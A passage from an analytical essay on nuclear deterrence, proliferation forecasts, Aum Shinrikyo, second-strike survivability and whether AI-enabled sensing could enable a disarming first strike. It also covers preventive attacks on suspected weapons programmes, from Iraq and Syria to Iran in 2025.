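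In his post, Hanson quotes some support from Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's. Sandberg plotted an index of weapons' theoretical lethality and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, an AK-47 rifle was about as lethal as a nuclear weapon, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. One reader objected that someone who steals a weapon does not pay what it cost to build.

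This is a good reply to the claim that the danger has been rising steadily, but a weaker one to Bostrom, who worries about a single discovery that breaks with the trend. Data from before such a discovery could not rule it out or give any reason to expect it.

### Forecasts of nuclear spread

For states, at least, the spread of nuclear weapons is a test of how quickly the ability to build a weapon leads to possession. In February 1963 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade. A month later Kennedy spoke publicly of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) describes many such forecasts. The most pessimistic was by the British writer Leonard Beaton, who thought in 1966 that there could be 32 potential nuclear states by 1995. *World nuclear forces*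 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counted nine nuclear-armed states in January 2026.

McNamara's list consisted of China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China, India and Israel now have nuclear weapons, and South Africa built a few and then dismantled them. The other four never built any. Pakistan and North Korea were not on the list but have built nuclear weapons.

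Yusuf argues that early forecasters paid too much attention to technology and too little to whether governments wanted nuclear weapons. In 1960 Denis Healey, later the British defence secretary, wrote that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted doing so, but within a few years several had. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of proliferation*, adds that American experts and officials shared a single view of the nuclear past and future, which suggests that their many forecasts were not fully independent.

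Forecasters also sometimes expected individual countries to take longer to build a bomb than they did. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. So the slow overall spread of nuclear weapons does not mean that governments can anticipate the next nuclear state.

The record shows that accessibility sets an upper limit on n, and n can stay far below it. But the countries that chose not to build the bomb had something to lose by building it, and many had a powerful ally to protect them. Someone in the apocalyptic residual has no such reasons for restraint. The bomb also never became easy to make, so its slow spread among states is weak evidence of what would happen if it had.

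### Waltz and Sagan

Not everyone agrees that more nuclear states would be a bad thing. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a slow spread would make war less likely. He expected the world to have ten, twelve or eighteen nuclear states some day, and thought it fortunate that they would arrive gradually, because rapid change can be unsettling.

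Much of his case applies the nuclear revolution thesis to new nuclear states, but he adds several arguments. A state that can deter invasion with nuclear weapons no longer needs extra territory as a buffer, which removes one cause of war. A state defending its own land usually cares more about it than the invader does, so its threat to retaliate is easier to believe. Nuclear weapons also make the balance of power easier to judge, because better missiles on one side do not make the other side's missiles useless.

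Waltz argues that leaders don't need to make intricate calculations to be deterred. They only need to care about the harm they would suffer, and anyone can see how destructive a nuclear war would be. This is his answer to the usual objection that new nuclear states may have irresponsible leaders or unstable governments. He thinks Western fears about poorer countries come partly from old imperial prejudice.

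Scott Sagan replied to Waltz in a book they wrote together, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He accepts that deterrence could work if states behaved as Waltz describes, but argues that military organisations often do not serve the state's interests. They follow fixed routines, protect their own budgets and independence, and tend to favour offensive plans. For deterrence to be stable, states must not attack rivals that are still building their first weapons, and they must have forces that can survive an attack and prevent accidents and unauthorised launches. Sagan expects armed forces to fall short on all of these unless civilians control them firmly, and many of the states likely to seek the bomb have military governments or weak civilian ones. He treats the United States as a hard test of his theory because its civilian control is strong, so if the problems appear there, they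 are likely to be worse elsewhere.

Sagan would rather the United States and Russia became more like some of the newer nuclear states, which keep very small arsenals, with the weapons disassembled, stored away from the missiles and under civilian control. He does not want new nuclear states to copy the large arsenals that the superpowers kept ready to launch at a moment's notice during the Cold War. Keeping arsenals the way these newer states do would make accidents less likely, but it might also make the weapons slower to use and easier to destroy, which would weaken the second-strike capability that Waltz relies on.

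Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) jokes that the debate is unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. Waltz holds that the probability of major war between nuclear states approaches zero, but the many-actors formula shows that even a probability close to zero adds up over many states and many years. His best defence is to compare this risk with the conventional wars that nuclear weapons prevent. That comparison depends on expected harm, as the last section explained, and a single nuclear war could do more harm than many conventional wars would have done.

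Experience since 1981 does not settle the debate. Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one. But even if each of nine nuclear states had a 0.1% chance of attacking in any given year (q = 0.001), there would have been a 67% chance of no attack in those 45 years. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and 2025, which Sagan can cite as evidence for his view, while Waltz can cite the fact that the fighting stayed limited.

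### The Khan network

Outside help has allowed some states to start nuclear programmes sooner than they could have alone. Yusuf finds that this help was a major factor in the long-run spread of nuclear weapons. The helpers were mainly the superpowers at first, but later included Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

The best-known supplier was the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. He worked in the Dutch enrichment industry in the 1970s, took designs back to Pakistan and led the laboratory that enriched uranium for the country's bomb. From the late 1980s he and a network of businessmen and engineers in several countries sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya also received a weapon design. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television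 in 2004.

The A. Q. Khan network let governments buy in a few years what had taken Pakistan much longer to develop, and it got around export controls by spreading its orders across countries and front companies. But Libya never got a working enrichment plant from its purchases. Iran built enrichment plants but is not one of the nine nuclear-armed states. North Korea is, but its early weapons probably relied on its own plutonium programme. Supply networks make a weapon more accessible mainly to customers who already have engineers and factories and are prepared to wait.

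### Aum Shinrikyo

Terrorist groups have fewer of these advantages than states, but Aum Shinrikyo had more of them than most groups. It was an apocalyptic Japanese religious sect with tens of thousands of followers, mainly in Japan and Russia, some of whom were trained scientists. Estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to more than a billion. It built its own chemical plant, probably spent tens of millions of dollars on nerve agents, and also ran a biological weapons programme.

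In the early 1990s the Aum Shinrikyo sect tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but caused no known deaths. Its chemists also made sarin, a nerve agent, which members released in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (2016). Ordinary explosives have often killed more people than the Tokyo attack did, for far less money.

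For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed leading members of the sect, some of them on death row, about how its weapons programmes had worked. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said at the study's launch that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but that biology requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." The sect could buy equipment and materials more easily than this kind of skill. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* treats the group as key evidence on bioterrorism because there are so few cases, which is also a reason to be careful about concluding that a better-run group would fail too.

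Punishment could in principle deter Aum, which had land, money and a leader who wanted to stay free, and which tried to hide its crimes. But by March 1995 it expected a police raid, and it attacked the underground partly to disrupt the investigation. It faced punishment whether it attacked or not, so the threat gave it little reason to hold back. Reassurance failed as much as the threat did, though no government could have promised to leave the sect alone after the Matsumoto attack.

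After the Tokyo sarin attack, several senior American figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits these predictions about 25 years later. No terrorist attack with such weapons has killed people on the scale they feared. Like the nuclear forecasters of the 1960s, these figures seem to have assumed that those who could obtain the materials would also have the skill and the will to use them.

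### Limiting access

Export controls restrict the sale of equipment and materials that a weapons programme needs. Safeguards are inspections and record-keeping that check whether civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. These measures can limit the number of nuclear states, n, but they do not make existing ones less likely to attack. If each state has a 0.1% chance of attacking in any given year (q = 0.001), the chance of at least one attack in fifty years is 36% with nine nuclear states and 71% with twenty-five. Delay also reduces the risk, because a state that takes twenty years longer to build the bomb cannot use it during those years.

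*Toward a More Proliferated World?* (Brewer, Goldenberg et al., 2020) attributes the small number of nuclear states to treaties, American promises to defend allies, and penalties such as sanctions. The promises are themselves a form of deterrence. An ally can do without its own bomb as long as it believes the United States would retaliate on its behalf. De Gaulle did not believe this, and France built its own bomb. If these promises become less credible, the number of nuclear states can therefore grow, which increases the risk for everyone.

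Brewer and colleagues saw these barriers weakening. Allies were losing trust in the United States, countries were finding ways around sanctions, and China and Russia were offering nuclear technology with fewer conditions. In 2026 the German broadcaster DW reported that researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute saw more governments turning to nuclear weapons for their defence. DW's examples were Finland and Sweden, whose nuclear policies have changed sharply since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the two countries joined NATO. A country that relies on an ally's weapons adds to n only if it stops trusting the ally and builds its own.

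Controls on materials suit nuclear weapons because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and very hard to make. They suit biological weapons less well because hospitals and laboratories use much of the equipment needed to make them. The main barrier to making biological weapons may be practical skill, which Aum lacked and AI models might help people acquire. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA so that fewer people need their own synthesis machines. Such rules would reduce the number of people able to misuse the technology without anyone having to identify which of them are dangerous. They would also inconvenience many researchers who have no intention of attacking anyone.

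## Hidden arsenals and the ability to retaliate

States that already have nuclear weapons deter one another only if enough of the weapons would survive a surprise attack. Hiding the weapons supports deterrence by raising s, the chance that the victim's forces survive. The next section covers the different effects of hiding a whole weapons programme.

In the worked case from the first section, s was 0.9 and deterrence held easily. If nothing else changed, s would have to fall to about 0.2 before attacking looked better than waiting. But a country whose forces are easy to destroy has more reason to launch them early, so its enemy's fear of being struck first, f, would probably rise too. With f at 0.3 instead of 0.05, deterrence fails once s drops below about 0.53. Vulnerable forces can also make greater lethality a danger instead of a restraint.

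### Submarines, mobile launchers, silos and bombers

The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, lists three ways to protect an arsenal: hardening it, concealing it, and having enough weapons of different kinds that some will survive. Each has drawbacks, and some create new dangers.

Missile submarines depend on concealment. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and the ocean is noisy. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other. But missile submarines are slow and expensive to build. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, according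 to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). Most countries keep only some of their missile submarines at sea in peacetime, and the ones in port are easy targets. Getting orders to a submerged submarine is also hard. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

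Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which can hide under netting or in tunnels and move at night. Winter-Levy says the United States has no such trucks because the public would not accept nuclear weapons on its roads. In peacetime the trucks stay in known garrisons, as Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, so they are well hidden only after they leave. Sending them out in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) describes the same problem with launching Russia's new long-range cruise missile early to protect it.

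Silos are at fixed, known positions and rely on concrete and steel for protection. Their missiles can launch quickly, and their communications are the hardest to disrupt. But an owner who fears losing them may plan to launch on warning, before the incoming warheads land, and then a false alarm could start a war. Bostrom also points out that a country that builds enough silos to be sure of retaliating may also have enough missiles to threaten the other side's forces, which makes the other side less secure.

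Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, as Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields showed. For this reason, the United States kept some of its nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times in the 1960s. The flights were very costly and increased the risk of an accidental or unauthorised attack. In January 1966 one of these bombers collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and two of its hydrogen bombs scattered plutonium when they hit the ground. Another bomber crashed in Greenland two years later, and the United States then ended the flights.

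### How retaliation became secure

For most of the 1950s the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and better means of delivering them. American war plans then put much more emphasis than later plans on destroying Soviet nuclear forces first in a crisis. The first American submarine armed with long-range nuclear missiles went on patrol in 1960, and both countries soon began putting missiles in silos. Bostrom reports a wide belief among strategists that by the mid-1960s each superpower had a reasonably secure second-strike capability, and that this created "strategic stability". Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes this stability as a situation in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis.

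The Soviet ability to retaliate was less secure than this history suggests. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Lieber and Press write that during some periods of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Pimpale describes a secret 1983 American study which found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. Yet the United States never attacked. An American president would have needed the attacks on submarines and silos to succeed almost perfectly at the same time, with no chance to rehearse, and may not have wanted a war anyway.

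Bostrom imagines a "safe first strike" scenario in which technology turned out differently. Missile submarines are easy to track. Nuclear weapons are more fragile, so one explosion destroys others over a wider area. Missile launches are very hard to detect, which rules out launching on warning. Whichever side struck first would destroy the other and survive almost unharmed, or would at least expect to, since Cold War planners largely ignored the possibility that smoke from burning cities would cool the climate. Bostrom thinks mutual fear could easily have led to all-out war.

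Unlike "easy nukes", a safe first strike would tempt ordinary governments, even ones that would much prefer peace, so keeping the weapons out of the wrong hands wouldn't help. Bostrom adds that the danger would grow if a nuclear attack also brought large economic gains, for instance because new manufacturing technology had made land and raw materials more valuable. In the inequality, cheap tracking lowers s and raises f, and the economic gains raise G.

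### A first strike on 100 launchers

Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a surprise attack has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, five survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. To have an even chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.3% chance of destroying each one.

A small arsenal is much easier to eliminate than a large one. If there were ten launchers, the same attacker would have a 60% chance of destroying them all.

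The attacker could also aim two warheads at each launcher. If the second warhead had an independent 95% chance of success, the probability of destroying all 100 launchers would rise from 0.6% to 78%. But if the first warhead missed because the attacker was wrong about the launcher's location, the second would probably miss too. Extra warheads therefore help less against well-hidden launchers than against launchers protected by thick concrete.

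Independence is a strong assumption for the defender as well, because all the launchers may depend on the same command link. If the attack breaks that link, the surviving launchers can't fire. The table adds a 10% chance of this.

| Case | Average number of launchers able to fire | Chance that none can fire |
|---|---|---|
| Independent outcomes | 5 | 0.6% |
| 10% chance that a shared command link fails | 4.5 | 10.5% |
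| The same, with a backup that works four times out of five | 4.9 | 2.6% |
| All launchers survive together or are lost together | 5 | 95% |

The possible link failure hardly changes the average, but it makes a complete failure to retaliate almost 18 times as likely. Building more launchers would not help much, because even with a thousand of them, the chance that none could fire would be about 10%. A backup that does not rely on the same link helps far more, which is one reason for letters of last resort and for automated systems such as Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz note that countries may adopt such systems in case a first strike cripples their command networks.

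In the last row, a single shared cause determines whether all 100 launchers survive or none do. For example, the attacker may rely on one source of intelligence that reveals every launcher if it is right and none if it is wrong. The average is still five survivors, but the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying every launcher and a 5% chance of facing all 100.

The example treats one surviving launcher as enough to deter. Winter-Levy says most academic specialists hold something close to this view, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. American policy has long followed a different view, damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty. Leaders who think this way might be tempted to attack even if several launchers would survive.

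### Whether sensors are ending concealment

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is making arsenals easier to find and destroy. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. According to Lieber and Press's policy brief, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today. If an attacker aimed three warheads at each of 200 silos and the outcomes were independent, about 150 silos would have survived on average in 1985. Today the average would be 0.2, if the missiles were still inside when the warheads arrived.

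Lieber and Press are more cautious about hidden weapons. They say that mobile forces remain a major challenge to find, and that the coalition fighting Iraq in 1991 had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. But radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have improved since then, and armed forces can process the data faster. They conclude that the United States should develop its counterforce weapons further and avoid cutting its nuclear arsenal, since a smaller arsenal gives an enemy fewer targets to destroy. They still expect the strongest countries to be able to protect their forces, but think weaker ones will struggle.

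Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas replied in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. This is a serious objection to the idea of a new era for every nuclear power, but it counts less against the claim about weaker countries, which may have noisier submarines, fewer of them, or none.

The newer dispute is about artificial intelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-based intelligence work may make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to locate. To find submarines, an AI system could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and radar satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Mobile launchers may be easier to find, because the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can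 examine. An AI system could narrow the search enough for an attacker to bombard the remaining area with nuclear warheads, even without locating each launcher exactly.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made the opposing case in a *Foreign Affairs* essay and in the 80,000 Hours interview. Seawater blocks radar, and better software does not change that. Underwater drones have limited endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances, so watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. An attacker would have to place some of its sensors in waters where the defender could sabotage them. The defender could also jam signals or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

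Many countermeasures on land are cheap. A country can hang netting over its roads, build decoy trucks or drive its launchers faster, even if its AI is worse than its rival's. The attacker would also have to find the submarines and the launchers at the same time, using a system it could never test against the real targets.

AI could also threaten the command networks that carry launch orders, and Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns of this. The American network has more than 150 systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, which a direct nuclear hit might not destroy. A cyberattack might still delay the response while the attacker hunted for the remaining weapons. But the intruder would probably have to stay inside the network for a long time beforehand, and if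 the victim discovered the intrusion, it could take it as the start of a nuclear attack.

### The case that AI will make a first strike affordable

Pimpale accepts that disarming a major nuclear power has been out of reach, but he thinks cost has been a bigger obstacle than physics. He expects AI to do much of the engineering work behind military hardware by the mid-2030s, which could cut its cost by a factor of ten. If an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker and loses the race. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender gains the advantage.

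In his scenario, the attacker builds large networks of satellites. Some use radar to search for submarines' wakes, and others use lasers to search below the surface. Underwater drones then follow each submarine. About 100,000 interceptors in orbit shoot down any missiles launched by forces that survive the first strike. He thinks the strike would be most feasible in peacetime, when the trucks are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a response.

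The cost estimate is the weakest part of this argument. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If all of that became free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold cut would also require the cost of making and launching the rockets to fall by about 70% to 80%. He gives reasons to expect some of this fall. For example, the price of expensive satellite parts mostly reflects design and testing. But technicians and materials would still cost money.

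His argument is stronger when he combines a first strike with missile defence. The United States now has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, and he puts each one's chance of success at 55%. Suppose five missiles, each with one warhead and no decoys, survive the strike on the 100 launchers. If the United States fires eight interceptors at each missile and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one missile gets through is under 1%. But a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, and the same 44 interceptors would stop about 24 of them.

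Decoys make defence harder because they cost much less than interceptors, and a decoy that fools one interceptor can fool them all. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably stopping a single North Korean missile soon after launch would take more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit, since most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. According to the essay, a strike alone is unlikely to disarm a major power, but a strike combined with defences plausibly could. The essay argues that nuclear weapons would mainly give a country time to develop its own AI and better protection. On this view, China could probably keep its deterrent, Russia would decline without an AI industry of its own, and smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm.

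Even a perfect missile defense would leave a country open to attack by other routes. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles, and a desperate government could try to smuggle a bomb into its enemy's territory.

Both sides of the dispute accept that much depends on speed. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could build what it needed in two to five years, which is less time than the United States is taking to build one submarine. Nets and decoys take much less time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that there could be dangerous periods if AI advanced faster than governments adapted, and that a sudden leap in AI would make their conclusions less certain.

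### What countries have shown they can do

The Cold War showed that a navy can follow noisy submarines through narrow waters. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, August 2026) reported that the US Navy had tried out AI-powered sonar against submarines during a large Pacific exercise. That is progress in hunting submarines, but a first strike would require finding all of a rival's missile submarines at once while the rival tried to prevent it.

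Underwater drones are further behind. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Orca, a very large American drone, is about five years late. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) concludes that, for now, physics keeps the seas far from transparent. Researchers have detected submarine wakes by radar only in certain conditions, and nobody has built the satellite networks or the vast orbital defences that Pimpale describes.

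Less is known about how easily mobile launchers can be found. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) says the United States was already working on ways to find them in North Korea and Iran, but that all countries keep such plans highly secret. A government that could find its rival's launchers would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of public evidence that anyone can do so is less reassuring than the physics of seawater, which makes submarines hard to detect.

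The more optimistic claims are also projections. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years. Horowitz thinks it is too early to judge empirically how AI affects strategic stability, because countries have barely begun to use it in their nuclear forces.

### Why a mistaken belief can be dangerous

Leaders act on what they believe about their forces, and those beliefs may be wrong. Horowitz describes periods of hype, when people think a technology works better than it does. A government might then overestimate its ability to find enemy weapons, or fear that the enemy has found the government's own.

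The inequality shows how two such mistakes can combine. In the original worked case, attacking looks better than waiting only once a state sees a 58% chance of being struck first. If the state also wrongly believes it has an even chance of destroying the enemy's ability to retaliate, it puts s at 0.5 instead of 0.9, and the threshold falls to 28%. It could then attack an enemy that has no intention of attacking and whose forces are as safe as before. As the first section explained, the inequality probably overstates the temptation to strike first when forces would in fact survive, but a leader in a crisis could overestimate it too.

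A government that doubts it could retaliate after an attack may put its forces on higher alert, rely more on launching on warning, or let lower-ranking officers order a launch in case an attack cuts them off from the capital. Horowitz expects such governments to take more risks with AI in their nuclear systems, such as relying on it to detect an attack. Each of these steps makes retaliation after a real attack more likely, but also makes a launch by mistake more likely.

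Rivals would probably notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors and have time to respond, but they might miss better software for analysing images a country already collects. A government that suspected a rival of such an advance could not easily check, and the rival could not easily disprove the suspicion without revealing how its intelligence works.

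## Hidden weapons programmes and preventive attack

A country that hides its missiles usually wants its enemies to know that it has them. But if a country hides a whole weapons programme, the weapons cannot deter rivals who do not know about them. Rivals who suspect a programme but cannot be sure may also attack to stop it.

Countries hide weapons programmes because rivals have a reason to attack before a bomb is finished, when its owner cannot yet use it to retaliate. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, summarise three strategies identified by the political scientist Vipin Narang. A country can hedge, building up civilian nuclear skills without deciding to make a weapon. It can hide its programme, hoping to reveal a weapon only once it is finished. Or it can sprint, building a weapon openly and as fast as possible.

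Reactors and enrichment plants are large or give off detectable emissions, but scientists can do the final work on a weapon in a small laboratory. Inspectors therefore concentrate on nuclear material. They may learn that a country could soon build a bomb, but not whether it has decided to.

### When suspicion leads to war

Suppose country A fears that country B is building a nuclear weapon. If B succeeds, power shifts towards B and A suffers a loss, L. A preventive war would cost A an amount C. If p is the chance that B really is building, and an attack would certainly stop it, A gains from attacking when

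p·L > C

If L is 100 and C is 20, A gains from attacking once it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that B is building the weapon. If the attack had only a 50% chance of working, the threshold would rise to 40%.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) disputes the view of many theorists that a large and rapid shift in power is enough to cause a preventive war. It points out that most such shifts come from military investments, which a country can choose not to make. If country A can see everything country B does, B knows that building a weapon would bring an attack, so it does not build one. The threat of preventive war then keeps the peace. Preventive war becomes a danger when B might finish the weapon before A finds out.

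A simplified version of their argument, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on the chance of seeing the programme in time. Suppose the weapon would be worth 30 to B, building it would cost 5, and an attack would cost B 50. If A has a chance v of discovering the programme in time, and attacks only if it does, B's expected gain from building is

30(1 − v) − 50v − 5 = 25 − 80v

This is negative if v is above about 31%. B then does better not to build, and A has no reason to attack.

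If v is lower, A cannot safely wait for proof, because B would be tempted to build. But if A always attacked, B would gain nothing by building, and A would be attacking for no reason. In the only stable outcome, B sometimes builds and A sometimes attacks without proof. A must then be indifferent between attacking and waiting, which happens when p is 20%. So four out of five attacks without proof would hit a country that was not building a weapon.

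If A lost only 10 by going to war, this would rise to nine out of ten, because A would attack on weaker suspicion. Debs and Monteiro likewise find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit countries that are not arming.

This reasoning assumes that B cannot prove it has no hidden weapons programme. Inspections can lower p, but only if A believes the inspectors. B must also expect that A will not attack if B admits the inspectors.

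Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* presents a model in which states must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. Fear of a shift can still cause war in this model, but less often than in models where states know what shifts are coming. A country may therefore be less likely to attack when it is unsure how much power will shift, even though doubt about whether a rival has a secret programme may provoke it.

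### Revealing a secret capability

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if the United States attacks, but has told no one about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to introduce a harder problem. The machine would have worked just as well if Soviet leaders had announced it, but some real capabilities stop working once an enemy understands them. Such a capability deters nobody if the government keeps it secret. If the government merely claims to have it, the enemy may not believe the claim, and if the government proves the claim, the enemy may find a countermeasure.

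In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, but it kept this ability secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to regain some of the ability it had lost.

Green and Long conclude in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and the enemy might struggle to respond. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about it. Other sources could provide similar intelligence, and Soviet air defence was likely to be slow to change its procedures. By contrast, the United States said nothing about Canopy Wing, an alleged programme for disrupting Soviet command networks, which the Soviet Union could probably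 have countered quite easily.

A government can sometimes show what a weapon does without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were effective while feeding it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure, which suggests that the deception protected the technology but does not show that stealth deterred anything. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that extreme secrecy can make a weapon less effective in battle because its users never get to practise under realistic conditions.

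This dilemma largely disappears once a nuclear weapon is finished. Learning that a country has a bomb does not give an enemy a way to disable it, so the owner can hide the programme and then reveal the weapon. The Soviet Union and Iraq had less freedom to reveal their germ weapons, because those weapons relied on surprise.

### Programmes that rivals did not attack

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949 without announcing it. An American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the explosion a few days later, and President Truman announced the test on 23 September. American intelligence had not realised how close the programme was to success and had expected the test to come years later. Some Americans argued for preventive war in these years, but Truman's government rejected it. Even before 1949, the Soviet army could have responded to such an attack by overrunning much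 of western Europe.

Israel began building a reactor at Dimona in the late 1950s, with French help, and told the American government that its purposes were peaceful. American experts who visited in the 1960s found no proof of weapons work. In 1986 a former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave photographs of the site to a British newspaper. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but other governments assume that it does. The case shows that deterrence depends on belief and does not require an announcement. Israel's silence also puts less pressure on its neighbours to build their own weapons, and on its allies to object, than an announcement would.

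North Korea's programme was partly visible. In the early 1990s inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, and American satellites could see its reactor at Yongbyon. In 1994 the United States prepared plans to bomb the site but negotiated a freeze instead. It had plenty of evidence that p was high, but it held back mainly because C was high too. North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, so a war might have killed a vast number of people. The freeze collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant whose existence had not been public.

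### The strikes on Iraq and Syria

Israel has twice destroyed a reactor before its owner could use it to make a bomb. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. On 6 September 2007 they bombed a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria, which the Syrian government had disguised and never declared to inspectors. Each reactor was a single building above ground, and neither programme could replace it quickly.

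Iraq responded to the first attack by trying to enrich uranium in secret. Inspectors largely missed this effort, which was much larger than the earlier one and came to light only in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues from Iraqi sources that the bombing set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, though it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. Iraq might have sought the bomb anyway, so it is unclear how much difference the attack made. But the attack certainly did not end Iraq's interest in the bomb, and it left outsiders knowing less about what Iraq was doing.

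No comparable Syrian programme has come to light since 2007, but Syria had depended heavily on North Korean help, and its civil war began less than four years later. Israel did not publicly admit to the attack until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian government to avoid retaliating.

### The invasion of Iraq in 2003

In March 2003 the United States and Britain led an invasion of Iraq, claiming that it had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors had returned to Iraq four months earlier and found no evidence that the nuclear programme had resumed. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

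Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the 2003 Iraq War. Iraq had hidden a programme before, so the lack of evidence of a new one did not reassure the American government. Investigators also found that Saddam Hussein had wanted to preserve some doubt about his weapons, partly to deter Iran. That doubt might have helped against Iran, but it encouraged the United States to attack. American leaders also had other reasons to want him removed, so they might have interpreted the same uncertainty differently if they had been less willing to go to war.

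### Iran since June 2025

Iran's secret enrichment and heavy-water facilities became public in 2002. In 2009 Western leaders revealed another enrichment plant, Fordow, which Iran was building inside a mountain. By June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The stockpile would have been enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further to about 90%, the level a bomb normally needs.

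Israel attacked Iran that month, and the United States joined by bombing nuclear sites. Israel said Iran was moving towards a weapon, but American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building one. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran has not said what happened to its enriched uranium.

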